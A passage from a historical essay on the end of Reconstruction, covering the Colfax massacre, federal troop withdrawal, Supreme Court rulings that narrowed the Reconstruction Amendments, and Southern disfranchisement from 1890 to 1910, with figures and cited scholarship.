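They made this decision only months after one of the worst massacres of the period. Both parties had claimed victory in Louisiana's election for governor in 1872, and rival officials claimed the local posts too. In the town of Colfax, a group of mostly Black Republicans occupied the courthouse to hold it for their side. On April 13, 1873, white Democrats attacked and killed as many as 150 of them. A sign at the site, which stood there into the 2020s, celebrated the day as "the end of carpetbag misrule in the South", as Reed College's *US v. Cruikshank* recounts. ("Carpetbagger" was an insult for Northerners who had moved south after the war.)

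Federal prosecutors convicted three men. A Supreme Court justice sitting in a lower court ruled against the convictions in June 1874, and the Supreme Court overturned them in 1876. Other prosecutions began to fail more often immediately after the 1874 ruling. About half of the Southern cases that closed under the Enforcement Acts in the four years before that ruling ended in a conviction, compared with fewer than 4 percent in the four years after it.

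A financial panic in the fall of 1873 started a depression that lasted most of the decade. Many voters blamed the Republicans, and in 1874 the Democrats won the House of Representatives for the first time since the war. Republicans could no longer pass strong enforcement laws without Democratic votes. In 1877 the Democratic House also held up the army's budget in a dispute over the use of troops in the South, and soldiers went without pay for several months.

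In 1875, Mississippi Democrats set out to win the legislature by force. In September, after shooting broke out at a Republican rally in Clinton, white gangs hunted down and killed dozens of Black people over several days. Governor Adelbert Ames asked President Grant for troops. Attorney General Edwards Pierrepont refused, quoting Grant's complaint that the public was "tired out with these annual autumnal outbreaks in the South". In November, officials in Yazoo County, which had a large Black majority, reported only seven Republican votes. The new Democratic legislature soon forced Ames to resign.

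John R. Lynch, a Black congressman from Mississippi, later said he had asked Grant why he did not send troops. By Lynch's account, Grant had meant to send them until a group of Ohio Republicans visited and warned him that the party would then lose that October's election for governor of Ohio. They also said the party would lose Mississippi either way. The Republican candidate in Ohio, Rutherford B. Hayes, won by about 5,500 votes.

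South Carolina's Democrats followed Mississippi's example in 1876. White paramilitaries killed Black people in several towns, and the Democratic candidate for governor, Wade Hampton, claimed victory by about 1,100 votes. The Republicans also claimed victory, and each party swore in its own governor, as happened in Louisiana. The presidential votes of both states and Florida were also disputed, and Hayes needed all three states to become president. A commission created by Congress awarded them to him by eight votes to seven. Democrats in the House let the count finish after Hayes's allies assured them that he would stop using soldiers to keep the last Republican governors in office.

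In April 1877 Hayes ordered the soldiers guarding the two statehouses back to their barracks. Democrats took over both governments within weeks. The army stayed in the South, though it had already closed most of its posts there. But Black voters and Republican officials could no longer expect soldiers to come if they asked for help.

Congress made this harder to reverse in 1878 with the Posse Comitatus Act. A posse comitatus is a group that a sheriff or marshal calls on to help enforce the law. For much of the 1870s federal marshals had called on soldiers in this way, and in northern Mississippi soldiers regularly escorted Klansmen under arrest. The act made it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress had expressly authorized it. The president could still send troops to put down an insurrection, but marshals could no longer use soldiers to make arrests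 without such authorization.

### Violence after the occupation

After federal soldiers crushed an early attempt to bring back something close to slavery, one planter said, "We ought to have waited till the troops were withdrawn." *Black Troops, White Rage, and Political Violence in the Postbellum American South* (Byun and Kwon, 2025) quotes him in its study of what happened after the troops left. The paper confirms with its own data that soldiers protected people while they were present, and it cites an earlier estimate that occupation made a county about 11 percent less likely to report murders of Black people the following year.

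Byun and Kwon mainly study the decades after the occupation, counting lynchings by county and decade in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina from 1880 to 1909. In their simplest comparison, counties within ten miles of a post where Black soldiers had made up at least a fifth of the garrison had 34.3 percent more lynchings. Former white garrisons made no detectable difference. The gap narrowed after 1910 but was still there in the 1920s. Byun and Kwon think that white communities remembered occupation by Black soldiers as a humiliation, and that politicians and novelists used the memory to justify violence for decades.

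White Southerners complained bitterly about Black soldiers, and Grant, then the army's commanding general, told his officers to station them where they would cause the least annoyance. Many went to forts on the coast. If the army kept Black soldiers away from the most hostile counties, the true effect may be larger than Byun and Kwon's estimate. Byun and Kwon found that cotton growing, plantation agriculture and losses in the war did not predict where Black soldiers served, although closeness to the coast, rivers and railroads did. Their result held when they paired each county that had had Black troops with a similar one that had not.

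Their evidence that lynching was more common where Black troops had served is fairly strong. They have less evidence for their argument that the government's mistake was to relax its control too soon. Every county lost its garrison, so they have no counties where soldiers stayed for thirty years to use as a comparison. The same numbers would also fit a theory that Black garrisons provoked a backlash however long they stayed. Nobody disputes, though, that the freed people suffered for the occupation and had been unable to prolong it.

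### Why Northern support ran out

The country could afford to keep enforcing the law, even in a depression. Republicans often gave cost as a reason for stopping, but the Justice Department's budget for courts and prosecutions in 1872, even with the extra money, was $3.2 million, or a little over 1 percent of federal spending. The political difficulty was more serious, and it grew every year. White Southerners who had lost one round of prosecutions could start again before the next election, so Northern voters had to support the same intervention over and over, and the white South only needed to keep going until they stopped.

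Other matters also competed for Northern attention. Scandals in Grant's administration had made voters suspicious of federal officials, and Democrats described civil rights enforcement as another form of corruption. Some Republicans left the party in 1872 over corruption and the treatment of the South, and Congress restored political rights to most former Confederates the same year. *Anatomy of a Failed Occupation*, published by AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, adds that military leaders lacked the will to continue.

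Racism made all of this easier. Many white Northerners who had opposed slavery did not see Black people as equals. Hugh Bond, one of the two federal judges at the South Carolina trials, was a Radical Republican who raised money for Black schools and gave Klansmen long sentences. He also believed that white people were superior and should remain at the top of society. After the trials of November 1872, he tired of the Klan cases and declined to return for a special session to hear more.

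In 1867 Republicans had reasons of both principle and political interest to support Black suffrage, and by 1875 both had weakened. Lynch's story suggests that political interest weakened first, at least for Grant, who by this account still wanted to send the troops. Enforcement had not always lost the party votes, since Grant won easily in 1872, a year after he sent the army against the Klan. By 1875 the party was weaker, and it expected that sending troops would lose more white votes in Ohio than it would save Black votes in Mississippi. Black Mississippians could not vote in Ohio and had nothing else to offer that would have changed the party's decision.

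### Whether 1877 was the turning point

Historians have dated the end of Reconstruction both earlier and later than 1877, the year textbooks usually give. Byun and Kwon, following Downs, think the occupation effectively ended in 1871, when the army lost its wartime powers. The legal historian Robert Kaczorowski, on whom Spaulding relies, says Grant's administration abandoned civil rights enforcement in the summer of 1873. Democrats had taken back most of the Southern states by the end of 1875, so the settlement of 1877 changed very little for a Black voter in Yazoo County.

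The historian Robert Goldman argues, however, that Black men's loss of the vote after 1877 was "neither immediate nor inevitable", and that the Justice Department kept trying to protect Black voters until 1893. Many Black men still voted in the 1890s, until new state constitutions stopped most of them from voting. Frieden and colleagues take this as a sign that Reconstruction had become firmly established, since it took more than twenty years to undo.

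The different dates partly reflect different questions. In 1877 the federal government stopped using soldiers to keep elected Republican governments in office, and from then on the sheriffs, militias and election officials of every Southern state answered to Democrats. But federal lawyers kept bringing voting-rights prosecutions. They brought only 23 in 1878, but 177 in 1881 and 201 in 1883, when Republicans held the White House. Few of these cases ended in convictions. In March 1885 Grover Cleveland became the first Democratic president since the war, and prosecutions fell from 107 that year to 8 in 1886 and 2 in 1887.

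## 1873 to 1903: how the Supreme Court narrowed the amendments without repealing them

Prosecutors in the 1880s also had less law to work with than the men who had broken the Klan. Congress had repealed little of that law so far, but the Supreme Court had narrowed it, mostly by ruling that the Reconstruction Amendments had never covered certain matters.

White butchers, not freed people, brought the first of these cases. In 1869 Louisiana gave one company a 25-year monopoly on slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans, and the butchers sued. Their lawyer, John Campbell, had left the Supreme Court in 1861 and then served the Confederacy. He argued that working at a trade was one of the "privileges or immunities" of citizens, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to abridge.

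The Supreme Court ruled against the butchers by five votes to four in the *Slaughter-House Cases* on April 14, 1873, the day after the Colfax massacre. Justice Samuel Miller reasoned that Americans hold both national and state citizenship, and that the Fourteenth Amendment's Privileges or Immunities Clause protects only the rights of national citizenship. His examples included using navigable rivers and asking for the federal government's protection abroad. Citizens had to look to the states to protect their other rights, which he left "where they have heretofore rested". He feared that a broader reading would make the Court a "perpetual censor" of state laws.

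Miller wrote that Black people's freedom was the main purpose of all three amendments. But his ruling left the freed people to seek protection from the governments that had passed the Black Codes, and it made the clause almost useless. Teaching American History's *Slaughter House Cases* reprints one dissenter's complaint that the ruling turned "what was meant for bread into a stone". Freed people could still rely on the amendment's promises of due process and equal protection.

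### Reese and Cruikshank

The Court decided its first two cases under the Enforcement Acts on the same day in March 1876. One began in Lexington, Kentucky, where voters had to pay a poll tax before city elections. William Garner, a Black resident, offered to pay on time, but the collector refused his money because of his race. The election inspectors then refused his ballot because he had not paid (case extract in Oxford University Press, 2013).

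Congress had foreseen this trick. The Enforcement Act of 1870 treated an offer to pay as payment and made it a crime for inspectors to turn such a voter away. But in *United States v. Reese*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that the Fifteenth Amendment "does not confer the right of suffrage upon any one". He reasoned that it only protects citizens from losing the vote because of race, so Congress could punish officials only for racial refusals. The two sections at issue did not repeat the act's earlier words about race, and Waite struck both down rather than read those words into them.

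Congress could have fixed the act by changing a few words, but Democrats now held the House, and Congress never made the change. The Court's reasoning did more lasting damage than the loss of the two sections because it confirmed that states could use property and education tests.

The other case, *United States v. Cruikshank*, was the appeal over Colfax. A jury had convicted three men of conspiring to deprive two Black citizens, Levi Nelson and Alexander Tillman, of their constitutional rights, but acquitted them of the remaining charges. The law they were convicted under covered only rights "granted or secured" by the Constitution or federal law, so Waite examined each right in the indictment separately.

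Waite wrote that the right to assemble was older than the Constitution and that the First Amendment protected it only against Congress. Federal law could have protected a meeting to petition the federal government, but the prosecutors had not alleged that this was such a meeting. The charge based on the right to bear arms failed for much the same reason. Waite also held that protecting life and liberty from murderers was the states' job. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take life without due process, but he held that it "adds nothing to the rights of one citizen as against another".

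On voting, Waite followed *Reese* and said the federal right was only to be free of racial discrimination. In the voting counts, prosecutors had not alleged that the killers acted because of race. "We may suspect that race was the cause of the hostility", Waite wrote, but prosecutors had to allege it. Prosecutors did allege race in two other counts, but Waite threw those out as too vague because they named no particular right.

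The defendants went free. A better indictment might have survived, which matters to the argument about what the justices intended. But Justice Joseph Bradley had already ruled for the defendants in the lower court in 1874, and convictions across the South had collapsed well before Chief Justice Waite wrote the Supreme Court's opinion.

### The state action doctrine

Waite's line about one citizen against another became the state action doctrine, the rule that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments and not private persons. The rule has a solid basis in the text, which begins its list of prohibitions with "No State shall". But under this rule the amendment did not restrain the employers, night riders and mobs who posed most of the danger to freed people.

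In 1883 the Court used the doctrine to strike down part of the Ku Klux Klan Act, in a case against a Tennessee mob that had seized prisoners from a law officer. Later that year it ruled on the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which banned racial discrimination in inns, theaters and public transport. The Court heard five cases together as the *Civil Rights Cases*, and only the one from Tennessee came from the former Confederacy. The others came from Kansas, Missouri, California and New York.

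Bradley wrote for eight of the nine justices. He held that Congress could correct what states did wrong but could not regulate innkeepers directly. The Thirteenth Amendment does reach private persons, but Bradley thought that being refused a hotel room had nothing to do with slavery, and that claiming otherwise was "running the slavery argument into the ground". The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Civil Rights Cases (1883)* quotes him as adding that a former slave must at some point become "a mere citizen" and cease to be "the special favorite of the laws". Andrew Johnson had made a similar complaint when he vetoed the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Frederick Douglass told an audience that the ruling had "swept over the land like a moral cyclone", as Myers recounts in *The Civil Rights Cases*. Congress did not ban this kind of discrimination again until 1964.

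The dissenter was John Marshall Harlan, a Kentuckian who had owned slaves and opposed the Thirteenth Amendment. In his dissent, reprinted as Harlan's *Civil Rights Cases*, he called the majority's grounds "entirely too narrow and artificial". He argued that railroads and inns did public work under state regulation, so their discrimination was partly the state's. He also cited the law on fugitive slaves. The original Constitution required states to return people who escaped from slavery but did not say that Congress could enforce this. The Court had let Congress enforce it anyway before the war, against private persons as well as officials. Harlan wanted Congress to be able to do as much for freedom, and Bradley gave no good answer in his opinion, even though the new amendments expressly gave Congress that power.

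### Rights the Court upheld

The Court sometimes ruled for Black litigants. In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), it reversed a Black man's murder conviction because state law allowed only white men on juries. On the same day, it let federal prosecutors proceed against a Virginia county judge who had kept Black men off juries on his own initiative. But two Black defendants in Virginia also asked to move their trial to federal court because their county's juries were always white. The Court refused, since Virginia's law did not mention race. States could therefore keep their juries white by taking the word "white" out of their laws and letting officials choose the jurors.

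In *Ex parte Yarbrough* (1884), the Court went further, unanimously refusing to release a group of Georgia men imprisoned for disguising themselves and beating Berry Saunders, a Black man, because he had voted in a congressional election. Justice Miller, who had written *Slaughter-House*, held that a government must be able to protect the elections it depends on from violence. He also softened *Reese*, writing that where a state constitution still limited voting to white men, the Fifteenth Amendment "did, in effect, confer" the vote on Black men (quoted in *Fifteenth Amendment*, a legal annotation). The ruling gave Congress a firm basis for protecting voters in federal elections, but a much weaker one in elections for sheriff or governor.

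San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from its supervisors. The law did not mention race, but the supervisors turned down about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that officials deny equal protection when they apply a fair-looking law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", and it freed the Chinese laundrymen who had been jailed for working without permission.

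These rulings required little of anyone outside the courts. A judge can free a prisoner, grant a new trial or leave a convicted man in prison with a single order, but putting thousands of people on a voting roll and keeping them there takes the cooperation of the officials who removed them.

### Plessy and Williams

Louisiana could not rely on the state action doctrine in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), because a state law required railroads to seat Black and white passengers separately. Homer Plessy, a man of mostly white ancestry, had arranged his arrest with a New Orleans citizens' committee to test the law. The Court had to decide whether separation by law was itself unequal.

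In Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), seven justices held that segregated railway cars did not violate the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice Henry Billings Brown wrote for the Court that the amendment required legal equality, not "social" equality, and that if Black people felt branded as inferior, they had chosen to read the law that way. A segregation law had only to be reasonable, and legislatures could consider "established usages, customs and traditions" in deciding what was reasonable. The Court thus let the white majority's customs help determine the rights that the amendment was supposed to protect against that majority.

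Harlan again dissented alone. He wrote that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep Black passengers out of white cars, and that "Our Constitution is color-blind". But in the same dissent he expected the white race to remain dominant, and in 1899 he wrote the opinion that let a Georgia county close its Black high school while it still supported high schools for whites.

In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), the Court unanimously rejected a challenge to voting rules that did not mention race. An all-white jury had convicted Henry Williams of murder. Mississippi drew its jurors from its voters, so he challenged the state's new constitution, which had removed most Black men from the rolls. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that the rules did not discriminate on their face and that "it has not been shown that their actual administration was evil". He distinguished *Yick Wo* because the laundrymen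 in that case had shown how the supervisors treated each group.

A law that names no race was therefore valid unless the challenger could prove discrimination in its purpose or its use. This is a reasonable rule of evidence, but McKenna had proof of discriminatory purpose and it did not change his decision. His opinion quoted Mississippi's highest court, which had openly said that the convention used every device the federal Constitution allowed to obstruct Black voting, and he treated this as a description of lawful conduct.

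Southern politicians were less sure that they had won. The law professor Pildes reports in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000) that they worried about what would happen when someone presented the missing proof of effects.

### Giles v. Harris

Jackson Giles brought the case five years later. He was the janitor of the federal courthouse in Montgomery, Alabama, and had voted there from 1871 to 1901. Pildes suggests that his federal job gave him some protection from employers who might have punished him for suing. Booker T. Washington, the most influential Black leader of the time, secretly chose Giles's lawyer and paid for the case, writing in code to hide his role. In public, Washington was famous for advising Black Southerners to put economic progress before political agitation.

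Giles sued for himself and more than 5,000 other Black men in his county. Under Alabama's new constitution, men who passed an easy test and registered before 1903 stayed on the rolls for life, but registrars were passing white men and refusing Black men. Giles called the whole scheme a fraud on the US Constitution. He asked for an injunction ordering the registrars to enroll him and the others.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Union veteran who had been on the Court for a few months, wrote for six of the nine justices (Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint much of his opinion in *American Constitutionalism*). He gave two reasons for refusing. The first was that if the scheme was a fraud, the Court would join in it by "adding another voter to its fraudulent lists". Giles therefore could not get on the list by proving that it was illegal. Pildes calls this "the most legally disingenuous analysis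 in the pages of the U.S. Reports". It is hard to defend, because the Court could have held the racial use of the test void and ordered the registrars to apply one standard to everyone.

The other reason was the Court's limited power to enforce a ruling. Holmes read the complaint as implying that most white people in Alabama were determined to stop Black people from voting. If so, he wrote, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". The Court would have to supervise Alabama's elections through its own officers, which it was not prepared to do. Apart from possible damages, he wrote, a remedy for "a great political wrong" had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches in Washington.

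Holmes's opinion in Giles v. Harris states more plainly than any other of the period that rights depend on enforcement. Unless someone else supplied the force, he said, a court could not protect a right that a whole white population opposed. He did not say that Giles lacked the right or that Alabama had respected it. Foner, in an essay carried by Bunk, points out that Holmes told Giles to seek relief from the "people" of Alabama when the case was about who counted as the people.

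Brown, who wrote the majority opinion in *Plessy*, dissented without an opinion. Justice David Brewer wrote that Giles still had a right to a remedy even though registrars had treated many others the same way. Harlan thought the Court lacked jurisdiction because the record did not show that enough money was at stake, but he added that on the facts alleged Giles deserved to be registered.

Giles sued again, this time for damages, as Holmes had hinted he could. Alabama's supreme court ruled that if the state's rules were void, the registrars had no authority to enroll him and so had done him no wrong, and if the rules were valid, the registrars were immune. In 1904 the US Supreme Court let the ruling stand, holding that it rested on state law.

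Congress had once done what Holmes said it should. Between 1869 and 1900 the House threw out more than 30 Southern election results because of fraud, violence or intimidation against Black voters, and it sometimes seated the losing candidate. But a month after Giles lost his second case, a House committee refused to rule on South Carolina's voting restrictions in a contested election case. It called the courts the proper forum and advised any citizen who had lost his right to vote to sue, if necessary all the way to the Supreme Court.

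### What railroads got from the same amendment

In May 1886, on the same day it decided *Yick Wo*, the Court decided a tax dispute between Santa Clara County and the Southern Pacific Railroad. Before the argument, Waite announced that the justices did not want to hear whether the equal protection clause covered corporations, because they all thought it did. Corporations soon became the amendment's most frequent users. The lawyer Charles Wallace Collins, who counted the Court's Fourteenth Amendment cases in 1912, found 312 about corporations and 28 about Black Americans. Corporations lost many of their cases, but the Court heard about eleven times as many cases about them as about Black Americans. Foner says that the justices mainly used the amendment to protect corporate "liberty".

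The Court also gave the railroads' claims a kind of scrutiny that it did not give Henry Williams's. Harlan also wrote the opinion in *Smyth v. Ames*, decided seven weeks before *Williams*, which concerned a Nebraska law that set maximum freight rates. Although the law did not take anyone's property on its face, the justices went through the companies' traffic and earnings line by line, concluded that the rates were too low to be fair, and upheld an injunction against the state officials.

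Some of the difference came from what the litigants were asking for. Nebraska's railroads needed officials to leave them alone, and could go on charging the old rates once they had their injunction, while Giles needed officials to do something for him. But this does not explain *Williams*, where the Court had only to reverse a conviction. Wealth helped the railroads, since they could hire experts to prove a law's effects and keep bringing cases until one succeeded. But wealth was not essential, since Yick Wo won even though he belonged to a group that federal law barred from becoming citizens. Like the railroads, he was asking officials to leave his business alone.

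### Who abandoned whom, and when

In 1889 the Brotherhood of Liberty, a Black group in Baltimore, published a book arguing that the Court's interpretations had put equal citizenship in danger. Foner largely agrees, holding that the Court drastically restricted the amendments and played "a crucial role" in the national retreat, although he calls that retreat "gradual and never total". He thinks the justices both followed and led public opinion. Newspapers in every region applauded their rulings, which helped restore the reputation the Court had damaged before the war by holding, in *Dred Scott*, that Black people could not be citizens.

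The political scientist Pamela Brandwein thinks later lawyers have misread the early cases. In *A Judicial Abandonment of Blacks?* (2007), she finds that the Court left Congress two powers in the 1870s and 1880s. The first rests on what she calls state neglect. In the *Civil Rights Cases*, Bradley described a crime as merely private unless "some shield of State law or State authority" protected the criminal. On her reading, a state that punished attacks on white people but ignored attacks on Black people provided such a shield, so Congress could punish the attackers itself. The second power came from the Fifteenth Amendment. Bradley thought it had created a new right, while the Fourteenth mostly guarded older ones, so Congress could punish anyone who attacked a voter because of race, whatever the state did.

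Brandwein also explains how Bradley could sneer at claims to a hotel room and still mean to protect Black people from murder. Republicans of his day ranked civil rights, such as property, contract and physical safety, above political rights, and put "social" rights last. On her account, the Court gave up social rights but kept the means to defend the others. She dates the real abandonment to after 1891, when a Court with new members changed direction, according to Legal History Blog's *Ewald Reviews Brandwein* (2012). *James v. Bowman*, which her article does not discuss, fits this timeline well. A week after *Giles*, the Court held in that case that the Fifteenth Amendment did not apply to private persons after all, and struck down the section of the 1870 act that punished bribing or threatening Black voters.

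Her reading of Bradley is convincing, and *Yarbrough* shows that some of the power was real, but it is less clear how much good it did. The state neglect theory could protect people only if Congress wrote a law to fit it, and Congress passed no new civil rights act between 1875 and 1957. Federal lawyers used their powers over voting in the early 1880s but seldom won convictions. The case law left room for enforcement, but this did little to help a Black voter in Mississippi when juries would not convict and a new president could stop the prosecutions.

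The legal historian Michael Klarman doubts that the justices had much choice. He calls *Giles* "among the Court's most candid confessions of limited power", a phrase quoted in Dickinson College's *Giles v. Harris (1903)*. Given white opinion around 1900, he thinks it may be implausible that they could have ruled differently, and unlikely that a different ruling would have changed much for Black Southerners. Black registration finally recovered after 1965, and this required action by Congress, the president and federal examiners as well as the courts.

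Klarman's account fits 1903 much better than 1876. When the Waite Court decided *Reese* and *Cruikshank*, Republicans still held the presidency and the Senate, and the national majority he describes was not yet settled. A ruling for the government would have left good laws available to the next administration that wanted to use them.

Pildes doubts that white opinion was as solid as Holmes assumed, even in 1903. Alabama's constitution passed its referendum by 26,879 votes, but twelve late-reporting counties with large Black populations had supplied a margin of 30,753. The constitution lost in the other 54 counties combined. Some of the twelve reported three times as many votes in favor as they had eligible white men, so officials had almost certainly counted Black men as voting to disfranchise themselves. North Carolina's voting restrictions won 58.6 percent of the vote in 1900, after violence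 had kept nearly all Black voters away. A ruling for Giles could not have enrolled 5,000 men in Montgomery by itself, but the many white opponents of these laws could have used it to fight them.

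## 1890 to 1910: how Southern states took away the vote, and which rights survived

By 1877 Democrats controlled every Southern state, but they could still lose elections. In Virginia, Republicans and a third party called the Readjusters won the legislature in 1879 and later the governorship. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) reports that opposition parties took between a third and a half of the vote for governor in the 1880s. In Arkansas, an alliance of white farmers and Black Republicans won 45.9 percent in 1888. Eleven Black Republicans from the South sat in Congress between 1877 and 1901. Democrats could usually hold off challengers with fraud and violence, but they had to organize both again for every election, and federal prosecutors might still charge the men who took part. Disfranchisement laws, which take the vote from people who hold it,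 promised to end these challenges permanently.

### The Lodge bill

Republicans had a chance to prevent this in 1890, when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress for the first time since 1875. Representative Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts proposed a bill letting voters in a congressional district petition for federal supervisors to watch the registration and the count. Federal officials would then make the final decision on who had won. The bill relied on the power over congressional elections that the Supreme Court had confirmed in *Yarbrough*. It passed the House 155 to 149. Southern Democrats spoke against it for weeks in the Senate, and in January 1891 a few Republicans from Western silver-mining states helped them set it aside.

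*Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins 2024) describes the new Southern restrictions as a result of this defeat. The dates don't quite fit for Mississippi, whose convention finished in November 1890, while the bill was still before the Senate. The delegates hurried partly because they feared federal supervisors. The defeat probably mattered more to the states that restricted voting later. Their leaders had seen a Republican president and Congress fail to protect Black voters even in congressional elections, and after the repeals of 1894 they had little federal election law left to worry about.

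### What a voter had to get past

To vote, a man had to pay a poll tax of $1 or $2 a year, roughly $30 to $60 in 2022 money. Sharecroppers seldom had cash except after the harvest. Voters had to pay months before the election and keep the receipt. In some states unpaid taxes accumulated, so a man who had missed several years had to pay for all of them at once.

Literacy tests required an applicant to read or write a passage, often from the state constitution, to the registrar's satisfaction. Under an understanding clause, a man who could not read could instead explain a passage the registrar read to him. The registrar chose the passage and judged the answer, so he could give a white farmer an easy line and a Black teacher an obscure one. Louisiana adopted such a clause in 1921. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that Black registration dropped by nearly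 30 percentage points in the parishes (Louisiana's counties) that used it, with little effect on white registration. The clause's wording was the same for everyone, so the way registrars applied it probably explains much of the difference.

Residence rules disqualified people who had moved recently. Mississippi required two years' residence in the state and one in the election district, and sharecroppers often changed farms at the end of a season.

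Other laws changed the ballot itself. Parties had printed their own ballots, sometimes in distinctive colors, so a man who couldn't read could still pick out the right one. Under the secret ballot, the state printed a list of candidates and often forbade anyone to help him with it. South Carolina's law of 1882 had voters put separate ballots for different offices into as many as eight boxes, and one ballot in the wrong box could void them all.

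A Black man who got past these barriers could vote in the general election, but the white primary, which Louisiana's Democrats adopted in 1904, kept him from helping to choose the Democratic nominee, who usually won.

### David Ryanes and the Louisiana constitution of 1898

David Ryanes, a former slave from Tennessee, had lived in Louisiana since 1860 and been a registered voter for thirty years (Medina 2015, *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*). Louisiana's new constitution required two years' residence, which he had, but it also required him to fill out an application in front of the registrar without help or notes, and he could read and write only a little. He could have avoided that test by owning property worth $300, but he owned none.

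A third route was the grandfather clause, which excused a man from both the literacy and property requirements if he had held the right to vote on or before January 1, 1867, or was the adult son or grandson of such a man. The text, reprinted by the teaching site History Matters, never mentions race, but Black men in Louisiana did not gain the vote until later in 1867. According to 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*, 111 Black men registered under the clause by declaring that their fathers were white voters. A man who qualified by any of the three routes still needed poll tax receipts for the two previous years.

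Ryanes sued, and his lawyer offered the convention's official journal as evidence of its purpose. The convention's president, Ernest Kruttschnitt, had told the delegates that one aim was to "perpetuate the supremacy of the Anglo-Saxon race in Louisiana". Kruttschnitt was now one of the opposing lawyers, and the judge, John St. Paul, had been a delegate. St. Paul refused to consider the journal, reasoning that the delegates' intentions did not matter when the text was clear. The same day, he ruled that an earlier suit by Ryanes barred this one. Louisiana's supreme court then decided that it had no jurisdiction over a case that concerned only political rights.

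A registration count from January 1898, given in 64 Parishes, changes the assessment of the constitution. Historians usually compare registration in 1896 and 1900, as Ryanes's lawyer did in court. Figures here are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Date | Black registered voters | White registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 128,200 | 125,400 |
| 1896 | 130,300 | 164,100 |
| January 1898 | 12,900 | 74,100 |
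| 1900 | 5,300 | 125,400 |

More than nine-tenths of the fall in Black registration came before the convention met. An ordinary election law of 1896, which changed the registration rules and the ballot, caused most of the decline. Some of the 90,000 white voters missing from the rolls may not have registered again yet. This much smaller electorate approved the convention by 36,178 votes to 7,578, and the delegates put the constitution into effect without another popular vote.

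Louisiana's constitution removed more than half of the remaining Black voters from the rolls, while about 51,000 white men came back onto them, some through the grandfather clause. The constitution was also much harder to undo than a statute. In 1922 the state had 598 registered Black voters.

### Which laws did the damage

The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that poll taxes and literacy tests mostly confirmed the loss of Black votes that fraud and violence had already caused, a view that Acemoglu and Robinson largely share. The historian J. Morgan Kousser replied in 1974 that the laws themselves removed a great many voters. Few states recorded votes by race, so researchers infer Black turnout by comparing counties with larger and smaller Black populations.

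Using this method, Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025) find that disfranchisement came in two stages, first manipulation of elections and then constitutional restrictions. In Mississippi, for example, about three-quarters of eligible men voted in 1876, even in counties with large Black majorities. Turnout in those counties had already dropped sharply by 1884, six years before the state adopted its new constitution. They estimate that across the South, secret ballots and multiple boxes cut Black turnout far more than poll taxes and literacy tests did. They don't conclude that the later laws were unimportant. By the time most states passed them, few Black voters remained, and Democrats could not have won the votes to amend state constitutions without first reducing the Black vote by other means.

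Gray and Jenkins reach nearly the opposite ranking. In their study of statewide elections over a century, a poll tax was associated with turnout about 18 percentage points lower in the South, a literacy test with turnout about 8 points lower, and a ban on voting by people who had finished a prison sentence with turnout about 10 points lower. The secret ballot had no detectable effect. They warn that states did not adopt these laws at random, so the figures are suggestive but don't prove that the laws reduced turnout.

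The disagreement may come partly from the years each study covers. Jones and colleagues look at the period just around each law's passage, when the first restriction would have the largest effect. Gray and Jenkins also include the twentieth-century repeals of the poll tax, which let poor people of both races vote for the first time. Ballot laws could therefore have reduced voting most at the start, while the poll tax did more to keep people out afterwards. Louisiana's figures support at least the point about ballot laws.

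### White allies and white losses

Democrats went furthest in North Carolina, where Republicans and Populists, a party of indebted farmers, had joined forces with Black and white support. After the 1896 election, the alliance held the governorship and both houses of the legislature. Democrats won back the legislature in November 1898 after a violent campaign against what they called "negro rule". The alliance still governed the majority-Black port city of Wilmington because the mayor and aldermen were not up for election that year. Two days after the vote, armed white men burned the office of the city's Black newspaper, killed at least fourteen Black people and perhaps dozens more, and forced the officials to resign. Alfred Waddell, who had led the mob, became mayor the same day. President William McKinley, a Republican, did not intervene, and nobody went to prison. The new legislature tightened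 voter registration in 1899, then proposed a poll tax and a literacy test, which took effect in 1902.

Most states needed their voters' approval for such changes at some stage. In *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States* (2024), Gray and Jenkins collected county results for thirteen of these votes in nine states. Ten of the measures passed. South Carolina's governor, Benjamin Tillman, won the vote for his convention by 31,402 to 29,523. The measures did best in the counties with the largest Black populations, which Gray and Jenkins take as a sign that officials falsified the count.

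All three defeats were in Maryland, where Black men still voted and Republicans could still compete. Many white voters there, including immigrants, also feared that the tests would disqualify them. But this fear cannot explain the 1911 defeat, because the property test Democrats proposed that year applied only to nonwhite citizens. It lost by the widest margin of the three, 83,920 to 46,220.

Farther south, the white voters who worried about their own rights were correct. Louisiana had 24 percent fewer white registered voters in 1900 than in 1896, despite the grandfather clause. Men had to claim the clause's exemption by August 31, 1898, and it covered only sons and grandsons who were already adults, so a white boy of fifteen who never learned to read would later face the same test as David Ryanes. Turnout in presidential elections from 1904 to 1948 averaged under 26 percent in the South,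 compared with 67 percent elsewhere. Gray and Jenkins suspect that literacy tests mainly excluded uneducated white people, since other laws had already removed most Black voters.

Some of these white men had voted for the change. Feldman argues in *The Disfranchisement Myth* that more poor whites in Alabama supported the constitution of 1901 than opposed it, and that many then lost the vote under it. White landowners in plantation districts gained most. Louisiana, for example, allotted legislative seats by total population, so the few white voters in a mostly Black parish also filled the seats allotted for the neighbors they had excluded from voting.

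The danger to poor whites was mostly political. In *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress After Slavery*, Althoff and Reichardt (2024) find no harm to white families' economic outcomes from Jim Crow, the system of segregation, voting restrictions and limits on Black workers that Southern states built after Reconstruction. Naidu finds that poor whites gained little from disfranchisement. They had given up some of their own political power, but their other rights did not collapse with it.

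### Rights that went with the vote

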